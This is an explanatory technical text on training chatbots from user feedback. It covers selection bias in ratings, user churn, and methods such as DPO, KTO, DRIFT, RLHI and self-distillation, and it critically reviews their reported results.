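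Opt-outs skew the sample if some groups use them more than others. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are lawyers, and 60% of them opt out because of client confidentiality, compared with 10% of everyone else. Lawyers then make up 4.7% of the users whose data the company can train on, less than half their true share. The remaining lawyers may also do less sensitive work than those who opted out.

Business contracts have a larger effect on how much workplace use appears in the data. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI acknowledges that its statistics understate workplace and educational use because they leave out business plans and Codex, its coding agent. A model with the same gap in its training data would learn about office work mainly from people who do it on personal accounts.

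A change in a company's terms can change whose conversations are in the data. Until 2025, Anthropic generally didn't train on consumer conversations unless the user had agreed or had submitted feedback on them, or the company had flagged them in a safety review. In August 2025 it announced that users of its Free, Pro and Max plans would choose whether to allow training on new chats and coding sessions, with the setting on by default. The change did not affect business, government, education or API customers. The new terms replaced a small group of users who had opted in or submitted feedback with a much larger group that includes everyone who left the setting on. The larger group is more representative of consumers, but a developer who compares feedback from before and after the change could easily mistake a difference between the groups for a difference between models.

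### Who reacts

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 1% of the answers they receive, and dissatisfied users rate 5%. The company gets eight thumbs-ups and ten thumbs-downs, so its observed approval rate is

$$\frac{8}{8+10} \approx 44\%$$

although the true rate is 80%. This is selection bias, a systematic error that more data can't remove.

If the company knows that dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond, it can divide the number of thumbs-downs by five. That leaves two, and $8/(8+2) = 80\%$. More generally, if $a$ is the observed approval rate and $k$ is the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users, the true rate is

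$$q = \frac{ka}{ka + 1 - a}$$

The company needs to know only the ratio of the two response rates, not the rates themselves. But an error in the ratio changes the result. Assuming 3:1 here gives 71%, and assuming 8:1 gives 86%.

Satisfied users can also be more likely to respond than dissatisfied ones, for instance when users give hearts mostly in friendly chats about companionship. If 75% of ratings are positive, roughly the share for Claude in late 2024, the true satisfaction rate is 94% if dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond as satisfied users, but 60% if satisfied users are twice as likely to respond as dissatisfied users.

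A common correction is to reweight by topic. The company calculates the approval rate for each topic, then averages those rates, weighting each by the topic's share of all answers. This works if the only bias is that people rate some topics more often than others. Suppose half of 10,000 answers are about code and half about writing, and that 70% of the code answers and 90% of the writing answers satisfy users. If users rate 5% of code answers and 1% of writing answers, whether or not they are satisfied, the plain average of the ratings is 73%. Reweighting gives the correct figure of 80%.

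It fails when the decision to respond depends on satisfaction within each topic. With the earlier response rates of 1% and 5%, the same 10,000 answers produce these ratings:

| Topic | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Observed approval | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 35 | 75 | 32% | 70% |
| Writing | 45 | 25 | 64% | 90% |
| Plain average of all ratings | 80 | 100 | 44% | 80% |
| Average reweighted by topic | | | 48% | 80% |

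Reweighting by topic raises the estimate by only four points because it doesn't correct the skew in ratings within each one. Splitting code into Python and Java wouldn't fix this, since annoyed Python programmers would still respond more often than satisfied ones.

The ratio matters less for comparing two versions of a model. The odds of a thumbs-up (thumbs-ups divided by thumbs-downs) equal the true odds of satisfaction divided by $k$, so $k$ cancels out when a developer divides one version's odds by the other's. The developer can therefore often tell which version users prefer without knowing how satisfied they are, as long as the same kinds of people use both and the rating buttons stay the same. But $k$ doesn't cancel when comparing topics with different ratios. If people readily complain about bad code but leave bad poems unrated, a reward model may learn to score the chatbot's poems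 higher than its code even when the poems are worse.

### Estimating the missing ratings

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), two researchers at Cisco, tried to recover true satisfaction from such ratings. They sort conversations into topics by meaning, then estimate each topic's share of satisfied users and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Finally, they average satisfaction across topics, weighted by the number of conversations in each.

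The difficulty is that a topic has three unknowns but only two useful observations: how many users responded and how many of them were positive. Eight thumbs-ups and ten thumbs-downs from 1,000 answers fit all of these cases exactly:

| Answers that satisfied the user | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |

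No statistical method can identify the right case from the counts alone. Morandi and Viswanathan use a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior, a range of values that the researcher considers plausible beforehand. If the priors are weak, the model gives no good reason to favour one row of the table over another. Their informed version assumes that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with a fairly wide range around both figures.

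The researchers tested this on simulated feedback. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback with four answers each, and counted an answer as satisfying if GPT-4 had given it at least seven points out of ten. To simulate who responded, they gave each topic a random response rate between 2% and 12% for satisfied users, and a random factor by which dissatisfied users were more likely to respond. Every simulated user who responded gave honest feedback. The clustering method couldn't assign 49% of the answers to a topic, so the researchers dropped them.

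They compared the estimates with the true satisfaction rate of 62.5%. The errors below are in percentage points:

| Highest possible response ratio | Plain average | Reweighted by topic | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, errors were 4 to 13 points with informed priors and 25 to 43 points with the plain average "across the same sweep". The detailed results support the first range but not the second, because the plain average's error was only 2.5 points when both groups responded equally often. In that case, the informed model did worse than no correction, because it assumed a bias that wasn't there.

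At a maximum ratio of 10:1, the four versions without informed priors gave estimates that were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. One assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often, so it could correct only for topic. Another allowed different response rates but kept them the same across topics, and its estimate was too high, at 85%. A version that let everything vary gave an estimate 32 points too low, with an interval from 14% to 53%.

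Much of the informed model's success comes from how closely its prior matched the simulation. The prior for satisfied users centred on a response rate of 7%, exactly the average of the rates the researchers had simulated. The paper also reports that the model's 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations, but the intervals were typically 40 points wide, and a range such as 37% to 77% is too wide to be much use to a company assessing its chatbot.

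Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can set its priors from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts it already has. Their shortcut assumes that about half of the answers are good and uses the ratio of thumbs-downs to thumbs-ups as the response ratio. In the example of 1,000 answers, with ten thumbs-downs and eight thumbs-ups, that ratio is 1.25. Dividing the ten thumbs-downs by 1.25 gives eight, the same as the number of thumbs-ups, so the estimated satisfaction rate is 50%. Any other counts would also give 50%, because the shortcut always makes the two numbers equal. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this isn't circular, since their priors are wide enough to cover a range of true satisfaction rates. But wide priors mainly make the estimate less certain, and the counts provide little information to move it away from the initial guess.

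The company needs some information from outside the ratings. It could pick 500 answers at random, whether or not anyone rated them, and find out how many were satisfactory. If 80% were, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points, far smaller than the informed model's. The company could then calculate the response ratio from this result and the observed approval rate, and use it until the interface or the users change. The hard part is judging the 500 answers, because annotators may not know what the users needed, and many users will ignore a request for their opinion even if the company picks them at random.

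### Users who leave

Dissatisfied users may also stop using the product, in which case they disappear from both the ratings and the random sample.

Suppose a chatbot has 900 English-speaking users, who are satisfied with 90% of its answers, and 100 Javanese-speaking users, who are satisfied with 40%. If everyone asks equally often, average satisfaction is 85%. Each month, 10% of the English speakers and half of the Javanese speakers leave. After three months, about 656 English speakers and 12 or 13 Javanese speakers remain. Average satisfaction has risen to 89% although no answer has improved, and the share of users who speak Javanese has fallen from 10% to under 2%. If the company now trains on the remaining users' feedback, the model will improve mainly for English speakers, and more Javanese speakers may leave.

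Hashimoto and colleagues analysed this loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They showed that repeatedly training on the users who stay can shrink a minority group even if the first model served everyone almost equally well. They proposed training for the worst-served group above a minimum size instead of for the average user, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to that group. However, trolls or mislabelled examples can look like a badly served minority.

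It is unclear how strong this effect is for today's chatbots. ChatGPT's growth among women and people who don't write in English counts against a simple account in which early, mostly male users shaped the product and drove everyone else away. But these figures cover only active users, and many new users can hide many departures. ChatGPT's ratio of good to bad interactions also rose, from about three in late 2024 to more than four in July 2025. Better models are a likely cause, but the ratio would also rise if unhappy users left.

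A company can check whose behaviour its data represent by following everyone who joined in a given month and including in the denominator anyone who later leaves. It should also look at what those who left asked just before they stopped. In the example, satisfaction among the original 1,000 users would not appear to rise if the company counted the people who had left as a separate group instead of ignoring them.

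### Whether to train for the average user

Even a perfectly representative sample doesn't settle what to do when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer to some kind of question and 40% prefer a long one. A reward model trained on their choices scores the short answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the starting model writes each kind half the time and the penalty for drifting from it is weak ($\beta = 0.1$), the best policy writes short answers about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of users prefer them. The choices also don't show how strongly users feel, so the 60% might have only a slight preference while the 40% find the short answers useless.

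For matters of taste such as length, a model should suit each user rather than the average user, because it can ask or remember what each person likes. The 40% can then have long answers without making everyone else's longer. But the right answer to a question of fact doesn't depend on who is asking.

An average also depends on whether the company counts messages or people. Counting each message equally favours heavy users, while counting each person equally gives the same weight to a daily user as to someone who has tried the chatbot twice. Neither method is neutral, so a developer should look at results separately by language, country and level of use before combining them.

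Knowing which group a person belongs to isn't enough to know what they want from a chatbot. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. More text in African American Language could still help a model understand these users, but a developer would have been wrong to assume that they wanted replies in it.

*Constraining Participation* (2024), a paper on feedback buttons in chatbots, objects to the aim of fitting outputs to particular users' preferences. It calls instead for companies to discuss the purpose and uses of language models with different "publics", including groups that the technology affects. Such discussions can't replace user feedback for finding most everyday faults, such as a program reading the wrong date from a photo. The paper's argument is much stronger when an answer affects someone outside the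 conversation. For example, a landlord who asks for a threatening letter to a tenant may give the result a thumbs-up, but the tenant has no way to rate it.

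## Training on logged conversations

When a model writes a program and the user replies, "No, use the date stored in the photo, not the date of the file," the company can record the program as bad, have the model write a better one, or use the words of the reply to find the lines that were wrong. Researchers have developed methods for training on stored conversations at each of these levels of detail.

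One simple method, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, is to fine-tune a model on answers that users praised. This leaves out most of the feedback, since users seldom write praise. Complaints are harder to learn from because training has to make a response less likely instead of giving the model one to imitate.

### Good and bad labels

DPO can make a response less likely without a separate reward model, but it needs two responses to the same request. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the usual objective of reinforcement learning, which is a high reward with limited drift from the starting model. For any reward $r$, the policy that best meets this objective is

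$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So a policy's probabilities imply the rewards it is best for, except for $Z(x)$. Calculating $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is far too many. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to one request, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the chance that a person prefers one response depends only on that difference. The loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ is therefore

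$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy gives them probabilities of 73% and 27% when $\beta = 1$. The two log ratios are $\ln(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ and $\ln(0.27/0.5) \approx -0.62$. They differ by 1, which is the difference in reward, but each is 0.62 lower than its response's reward. DPO cancels this offset by subtracting one log ratio from the other, so it can't use a log that holds only one answer and a thumbs-down.

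Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced the second response with a baseline. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It needs only a good or bad label for each response. With $r_\theta = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is good} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))\big] & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

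The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the starting model. To reduce the loss on a good answer, training has to raise that answer's probability by more than this drift, so the model has to learn what specifically makes the answer good.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an unequal number of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the good examples together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. In Cider Chat, where about seven in eight messages that expressed a feeling were negative, each good answer would need 7 to 10.5 times the weight of a bad one.

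KTO also gives little weight to examples far from the baseline. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose log ratio is 50 away from the baseline has less than 3% of the maximum effect on training. This helps when the label is wrong, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also limit what the model learns from correct but difficult examples.

The researchers tested KTO on existing comparisons from annotators and Reddit votes, splitting each comparison into one good and one bad example. GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's answer was better than the one in the dataset. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On Llama-7B, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

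In another test, they kept only one response per request, which removed all the pairs and 72% of the data. Mistral-7B, an open model, won 63.1% of comparisons when they trained it with KTO on the remaining data, against 60.0% when they trained it with DPO on all the pairs. The margin of error was over 3.5 points on each figure, so the test shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO.

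Researchers still use KTO, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual. But the labels in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments came from people who were asked to compare answers or chose to vote on them. A user's complaint may reflect a bad mood or a justified refusal by the model, and KTO cannot correct for which users complain.

### DRIFT: a complaint and a new answer

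A developer can also have the model write the missing response in a pair. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer that dissatisfied a user as the rejected response. The current model then writes the preferred response, given the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. After DPO training on these pairs, the improved model writes new preferred responses for the next round.

Nobody checks that the new answer is better. Assuming it is better is reasonable when GPT-3.5 wrote the old answer and the model in training is newer. The assumption is riskier when a company's current model wrote both answers, because the new program may read the wrong date too.

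The team used about 11,000 complaints from WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled. They first trained the models on 491 cases in which a revised answer had satisfied the user after an earlier one had not. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, two open models from Alibaba. Language models judged both tests: WildBench, which uses difficult requests from WildChat, and AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. These are the results after two rounds:

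| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score | 48.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 37.7% | 46.6% | 36.7% | 45.3% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 39.7% | 42.7% | 43.6% | 44.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.23% improvement on WildBench for the 7B model, but this is relative to its starting score, and the absolute gain is three points. Adjusting for length reduces the two models' AlpacaEval gains from nearly nine points each to three points and just over one. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, and on WildBench the two models' answers had become 10% and 22% longer.

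It is also unclear how much the users contributed. When the 7B model wrote its preferred answers without seeing the complaints, it still scored 51.0 on WildBench, so what the users said made little difference. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had chosen the rejected answers and no user was involved. The 7B model scored 50.3, slightly worse than with users' complaints, and the 14B model scored 59.3, slightly better. The two datasets contain different requests, so this isn't a clean comparison. A better one would pair the new answers with old ones from the same log that nobody had complained about.

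The gain was smaller for a stronger model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. Its WildBench score rose from 60.8 to 61.7 in the first round and fell to 60.9 in the second. The team trained only Qwen2.5-7B for more than two rounds. That model's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. Training on complaints did not noticeably increase toxic answers.

### WildFeedback: an answer that meets the complaint

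DRIFT has the model try to write a better answer, whereas Shi and colleagues tried to work out what the user had wanted. For each complaint in their WildFeedback data, GPT-4 summarized the preference behind it, such as a wish for short, direct answers. A model then wrote the preferred answer using this summary as an instruction. The instruction also required a safe response, because some users want harmful content.

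The team made two versions of the data. In one, GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer and ChatGPT's original answer was the rejected one, which gave 20,281 pairs. In the other, the model in training wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Small models did not follow the summaries very well. Only about half of their preferred answers suited the user better than the alternative, compared with over 70% of GPT-4's, so the team discarded the pairs in which the preferred answer did not suit the user better.

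They trained three small open models on the preferred answers and then on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they prepared 20,000 requests from UltraFeedback in the same two ways, except that GPT-4 picked the better answer on its own judgment. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after the adjustment for length, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Model | Before | Own answers, UltraFeedback | Own answers, WildFeedback | GPT-4's answers, UltraFeedback | GPT-4's answers, WildFeedback |
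|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 28.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 38.3% | 42.6% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

Training on WildFeedback raised the win rate by 5 to 14 points. Training on UltraFeedback produced most of the same gain, so users' complaints account for only a small part of it. The difference between the two datasets ranged from 4.3 points in favour of WildFeedback to 1.2 points against it. Shi and colleagues write that models trained on WildFeedback consistently did better, but Qwen 2's results with GPT-4's answers are an exception.

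The advantage was clearer on WildFeedback's own test of 540 requests from WildChat users who were not in the training data. GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback to the one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of cases and the reverse in 38.8%. When GPT-4 also saw a summary of what the user had wanted, it preferred the WildFeedback model in 50.8% of cases. This comes closer to measuring whether the model gave users what they wanted, although GPT-4 wrote the summaries for both the training and the test. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time.

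### RLHI: a rewrite and a user's history

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). Both of its methods use a short description of each user's preferences, which a language model writes from the user's past conversations. Preferences varied among 5,000 WildChat users, with 60% wanting expert-level answers and 24% wanting answers a beginner could follow.

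When a user corrects an answer, the model rewrites it based on the user's own words. In the photo case, the rewritten program would read the date stored in the photo, as the user asked. An existing reward model scores the rewrites, and the team discards any that score lower than the original. The model then trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred response, the original as the rejected one, and the description of the user added to the request.

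Many requests have no useful follow-up from the user. For each of these, the model generates 64 answers, and the reward model scores them using the description of the user. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. This method can use a request even if the user never reacted to the answer, but it relies on the reward model's estimate of what that user would like.

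The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildChat and tested it on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations and judged whether the user would prefer the trained model's answer or ChatGPT's original. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2, again adjusted for length. Both methods had a control that was the same except for the information about the user:

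| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Answers rewritten from the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards based on the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

On the WildChat test, rewriting raised the share by 19.5 points, 5.7 of which came from the user's feedback. The user's history added 3.4 points to the other method. Both gains are worthwhile, and one would expect them in answers for a particular user. On AlpacaEval, whose questions don't come from known users, the feedback added half a point and the history 0.9. The general reward model produced nearly all of the striking 77.9% score.

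Ten people also compared the answers, judging 50 turns each. They preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. This is better evidence than an LLM judge alone, but these people were not the users who had made the requests, and they did not compare the trained models with the controls.

When the researchers kept all the rewrites instead of filtering them, the gain on the WildChat test fell from about 23 points to 2.5. Some users had given harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests, and some of the requests were poor. Feedback from 1,268 users produced a better model than the same amount from ten users.

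Jin and colleagues also report that rewriting raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The tests have known answers, so nobody had to judge the responses. But the feedback came from simulated users, who relied on annotators' labels to point out the faulty step in 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Real users who ask for help with a problem often can't say which step is wrong.

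Rewriting uses the user's feedback to produce a second answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, instead train a model to produce each response from the request and the feedback that response received. After training, they give the model a request together with praise, so that it writes the kind of answer that would earn such praise. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the feedback in their experiments. Training on feedback in the style of an ordinary user raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 5.8 points, which was 2.5 points less than the gain from feedback in the style of an expert reviewer.

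### Self-distillation: which words were wrong

All the pairs above treat a response as a whole, so a program with one wrong line counts as a bad program. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's follow-up message to judge each token of the response separately. Their method needs no labels, second response or reward model.

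The method relies on the fact that models can often correct an answer once the user says what is wrong with it. Let $x$ be the conversation up to the request, $y$ the response and $o$ the user's follow-up message. The ordinary policy is $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$. The hindsight policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o)$ is the same model with the follow-up added to its prompt, along with a note that this is a future user message that should guide the answer. Training moves the ordinary policy towards the hindsight policy, so that the model's first response becomes more like the one it would have written after seeing the follow-up. This is a form of distillation, which usually trains one model to match another's probabilities, but here the same model provides the probabilities to match.

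The method calculates an advantage for each token $y_i$ of the original response. Let $p_i$ be the token's probability under the ordinary policy and $q_i$ its probability under the hindsight policy, both given the tokens before it, $y_{<i}$. The advantage is

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

A token gets a negative advantage if it becomes less likely once the model has seen the follow-up, and a positive advantage if it becomes more likely.

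One of the paper's examples is a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Here is the calculation for the first three tokens, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability before the follow-up | Probability after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.65 | $\ln(0.65/0.60) \approx +0.1$ |
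| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | $\ln(0.05/0.50) \approx -2.3$ |
| water | 0.90 | 0.80 | $\ln(0.80/0.90) \approx -0.1$ |

Almost all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model kept writing when it should have stopped. Little falls on "Water", because the sentence has to continue somehow after the comma. A thumbs-down on the whole response would also have penalized "YES", the part the user wanted.

Training on one new conversation has these steps:

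1. The model reads the context $x$ and writes a response $y$, and the system stores the probability of each token.
2. The user replies with $o$.
3. The model reads $x$ and $o$ together and calculates the probability of each token in $y$ again, without writing anything new.
4. The system subtracts the logarithms to get the advantages.
5. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in context $x$, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

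The loss behind this update compares the whole range of possible next tokens at each position:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\Big\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\Big)$$

The bar means that the hindsight policy stays fixed during the update. Otherwise training could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore what users say. Suppose that after "YES" the model can only write the comma or stop, with equal probability. Seeing the follow-up changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95. The loss at this position is then $0.5\ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.95) \approx 0.83$, and it reaches zero when the model stops 95% of the time without seeing the follow-up. In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the advantages of the tokens in the response instead of calculating the full sum. They prove that this gives the same update on average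 for responses the current model wrote.

The method doesn't need a classifier to recognize feedback, because an irrelevant message hardly changes the probabilities. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27\*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout. After a request to rewrite an email in a formal tone, informal words such as "Hey" got large negative advantages. But the first request hadn't mentioned formality, so if the user had only changed their mind, the update would make the model more formal with people who never asked for it.

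The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback collection, which contained about 50,000 responses with a follow-up. The team trained two Qwen3 models from Alibaba and two versions of Olmo 3, one taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one after DPO. Each cell gives the score before and after training:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
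|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4.1 judged those on Arena-Hard, whose hard prompts are mostly about mathematics and code. IFEval uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as word limits. MMLU-Pro consists of knowledge questions with known answers.

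Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, by far the largest gain, but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. The other three models gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points on AlpacaEval. The team chose the learning rate (the size of each update) by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may explain part of its lead. Gains on IFEval were at most 1.3 points, or about seven of its 541 prompts. The evidence suggests a small improvement in following instructions and little change in knowledge, as one would expect from users' follow-up messages.

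GPT-4 had already selected these conversations because they contained signs of feedback. When the researchers used 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on hard prompts dropped by 0.6. The method can therefore learn from unfiltered logs, but it works better when the useful conversations have already been selected. The paper compares the trained models only with the originals and with plain fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether self-distillation improves a model more than DRIFT or RLHI would with the same conversations.

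The same method adapted quickly to a single simulated user's style. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked short, casual explanations, and also judged Qwen3-4B's summaries. It preferred them to the original Qwen3-4B's summaries more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. Real people are less consistent and don't comment on style after every answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method maximizes the user's hidden reward if users choose their replies according to how much they value the answer, and if the model draws the statistically correct inference from each reply. Both assumptions are idealized, and the second matters most in practice. If the model has learned that cameras store the date inside the photo, it can infer from "All the dates are wrong" which line caused the error. Otherwise it may pick the wrong line, and training then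 reinforces the mistake. The researchers also warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation, so a user who praises a harmful answer may make such answers more likely.

### The cost of another model's old responses

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the responses in WildChat, so the responses are off-policy for every model in these experiments, and many of the complaints may be about mistakes that a newer model seldom makes. Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to responses the new model is likely to write, but they also need to know how likely the old model was to write them, and WildChat doesn't include those probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore trained on the old responses without a correction and acknowledge that this biases the result.

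Training a model to imitate the logged responses harms it the most. As a check, the same study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the ChatGPT answers in its 14,000 conversations. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, and its scores fell by 8.7 points on IFEval and 6.9 on MMLU-Pro. Self-distillation on the same conversations had raised the AlpacaEval and IFEval scores. Many of the ChatGPT answers came from a weaker model, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

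Choosing only answers that satisfied users doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested SPIN, an earlier method that treats a stored satisfying answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. After two rounds of SPIN, Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score had fallen from 48.7 to 37.9. A user who was happy with a GPT-3.5 answer in 2023 had not seen what a newer model would have written, so their approval doesn't show that the old answer is better.

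Old answers are safer as examples of what to avoid, which is how DRIFT uses them. However, the DPO loss can then fall without the model improving. With $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the rejected answer's log probability by 20 reduces the pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.13, even if the preferred answer is no more likely than before and the model would never have written the rejected one.

A model can still benefit from training on another model's responses if the other model is much better. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, Phi 3 and Llama 3 gained more from GPT-4's answers than from their own, while Qwen 2, the strongest of the three at the start, gained more from its own. WildReward also reported better results when the model wrote new responses during training than when it wrote them all beforehand.

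To avoid imitating ChatGPT, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers in WildChat with new ones written by Llama. But they kept the users' messages, so each complaint follows an answer that the user never saw. For example, a user might have corrected ChatGPT's program for not reading the date stored in a photo. If Llama's program already reads that date, the correction is about a fault it doesn't have. A company that wants real reactions to its current model's answers has to collect feedback from people using that model.

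## Training on live users

A company can train on users' reactions to its current model, release an improved version, and then collect reactions to that one. Researchers call this online reinforcement learning.

### How the loop works

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, can go through such a loop several times a day. In their March 2026 post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues describe these steps:

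1. Cursor serves one version of the model and records how users react to its responses.
2. Its data pipeline converts the reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor updates the model's parameters using these rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a fixed set of coding tests and looks for significant drops in its scores.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one, and the next round starts with new reactions.

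Suppose the first version of a model writes photo programs that read the wrong date. Users complain, and the next version writes programs that read the date stored in the photo but overwrite one of two photos taken in the same second. Users soon complain about that too. A developer who trains on a fixed log wouldn't find out about the second fault, because the log ended before anyone had used a version with that fault.

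Companies can use users' reactions in two ways. Cursor updates its model directly from the rewards for responses users saw. Meta first trained a reward model on users' reactions and then trained the chatbot on that model's scores, so it didn't need live users at every step. Cursor's approach avoids the errors of a reward model, but real users receive every bad response it learns from.

In 2023, Xu and colleagues at Meta trained BlenderBot 3x on conversations and feedback from users of the previous version, BlenderBot 3, who had agreed to share their data. Much of the work went into learning from helpful users without learning from those who tried to provoke toxic replies. People preferred the new version in conversation, and it gave safer responses in difficult situations.

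In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), Chen and colleagues repeatedly had people play a game with a model, then trained the model on the conversations. A person described a set of abstract shapes, and the model had to select the right ones. If it chose wrongly, the person might rephrase the description or express frustration. After each round of games, the researchers had the model rate its past actions based on what the person said next, then trained it on those ratings. Over thousands of interactions, the share of games it completed rose from 31% to 82% without any annotators. This is good evidence that a model can keep learning from people's replies over several rounds. However, each game had one correct solution and a player who knew it, which is rarely true when someone asks a chatbot for advice.

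### Why old responses lose their value

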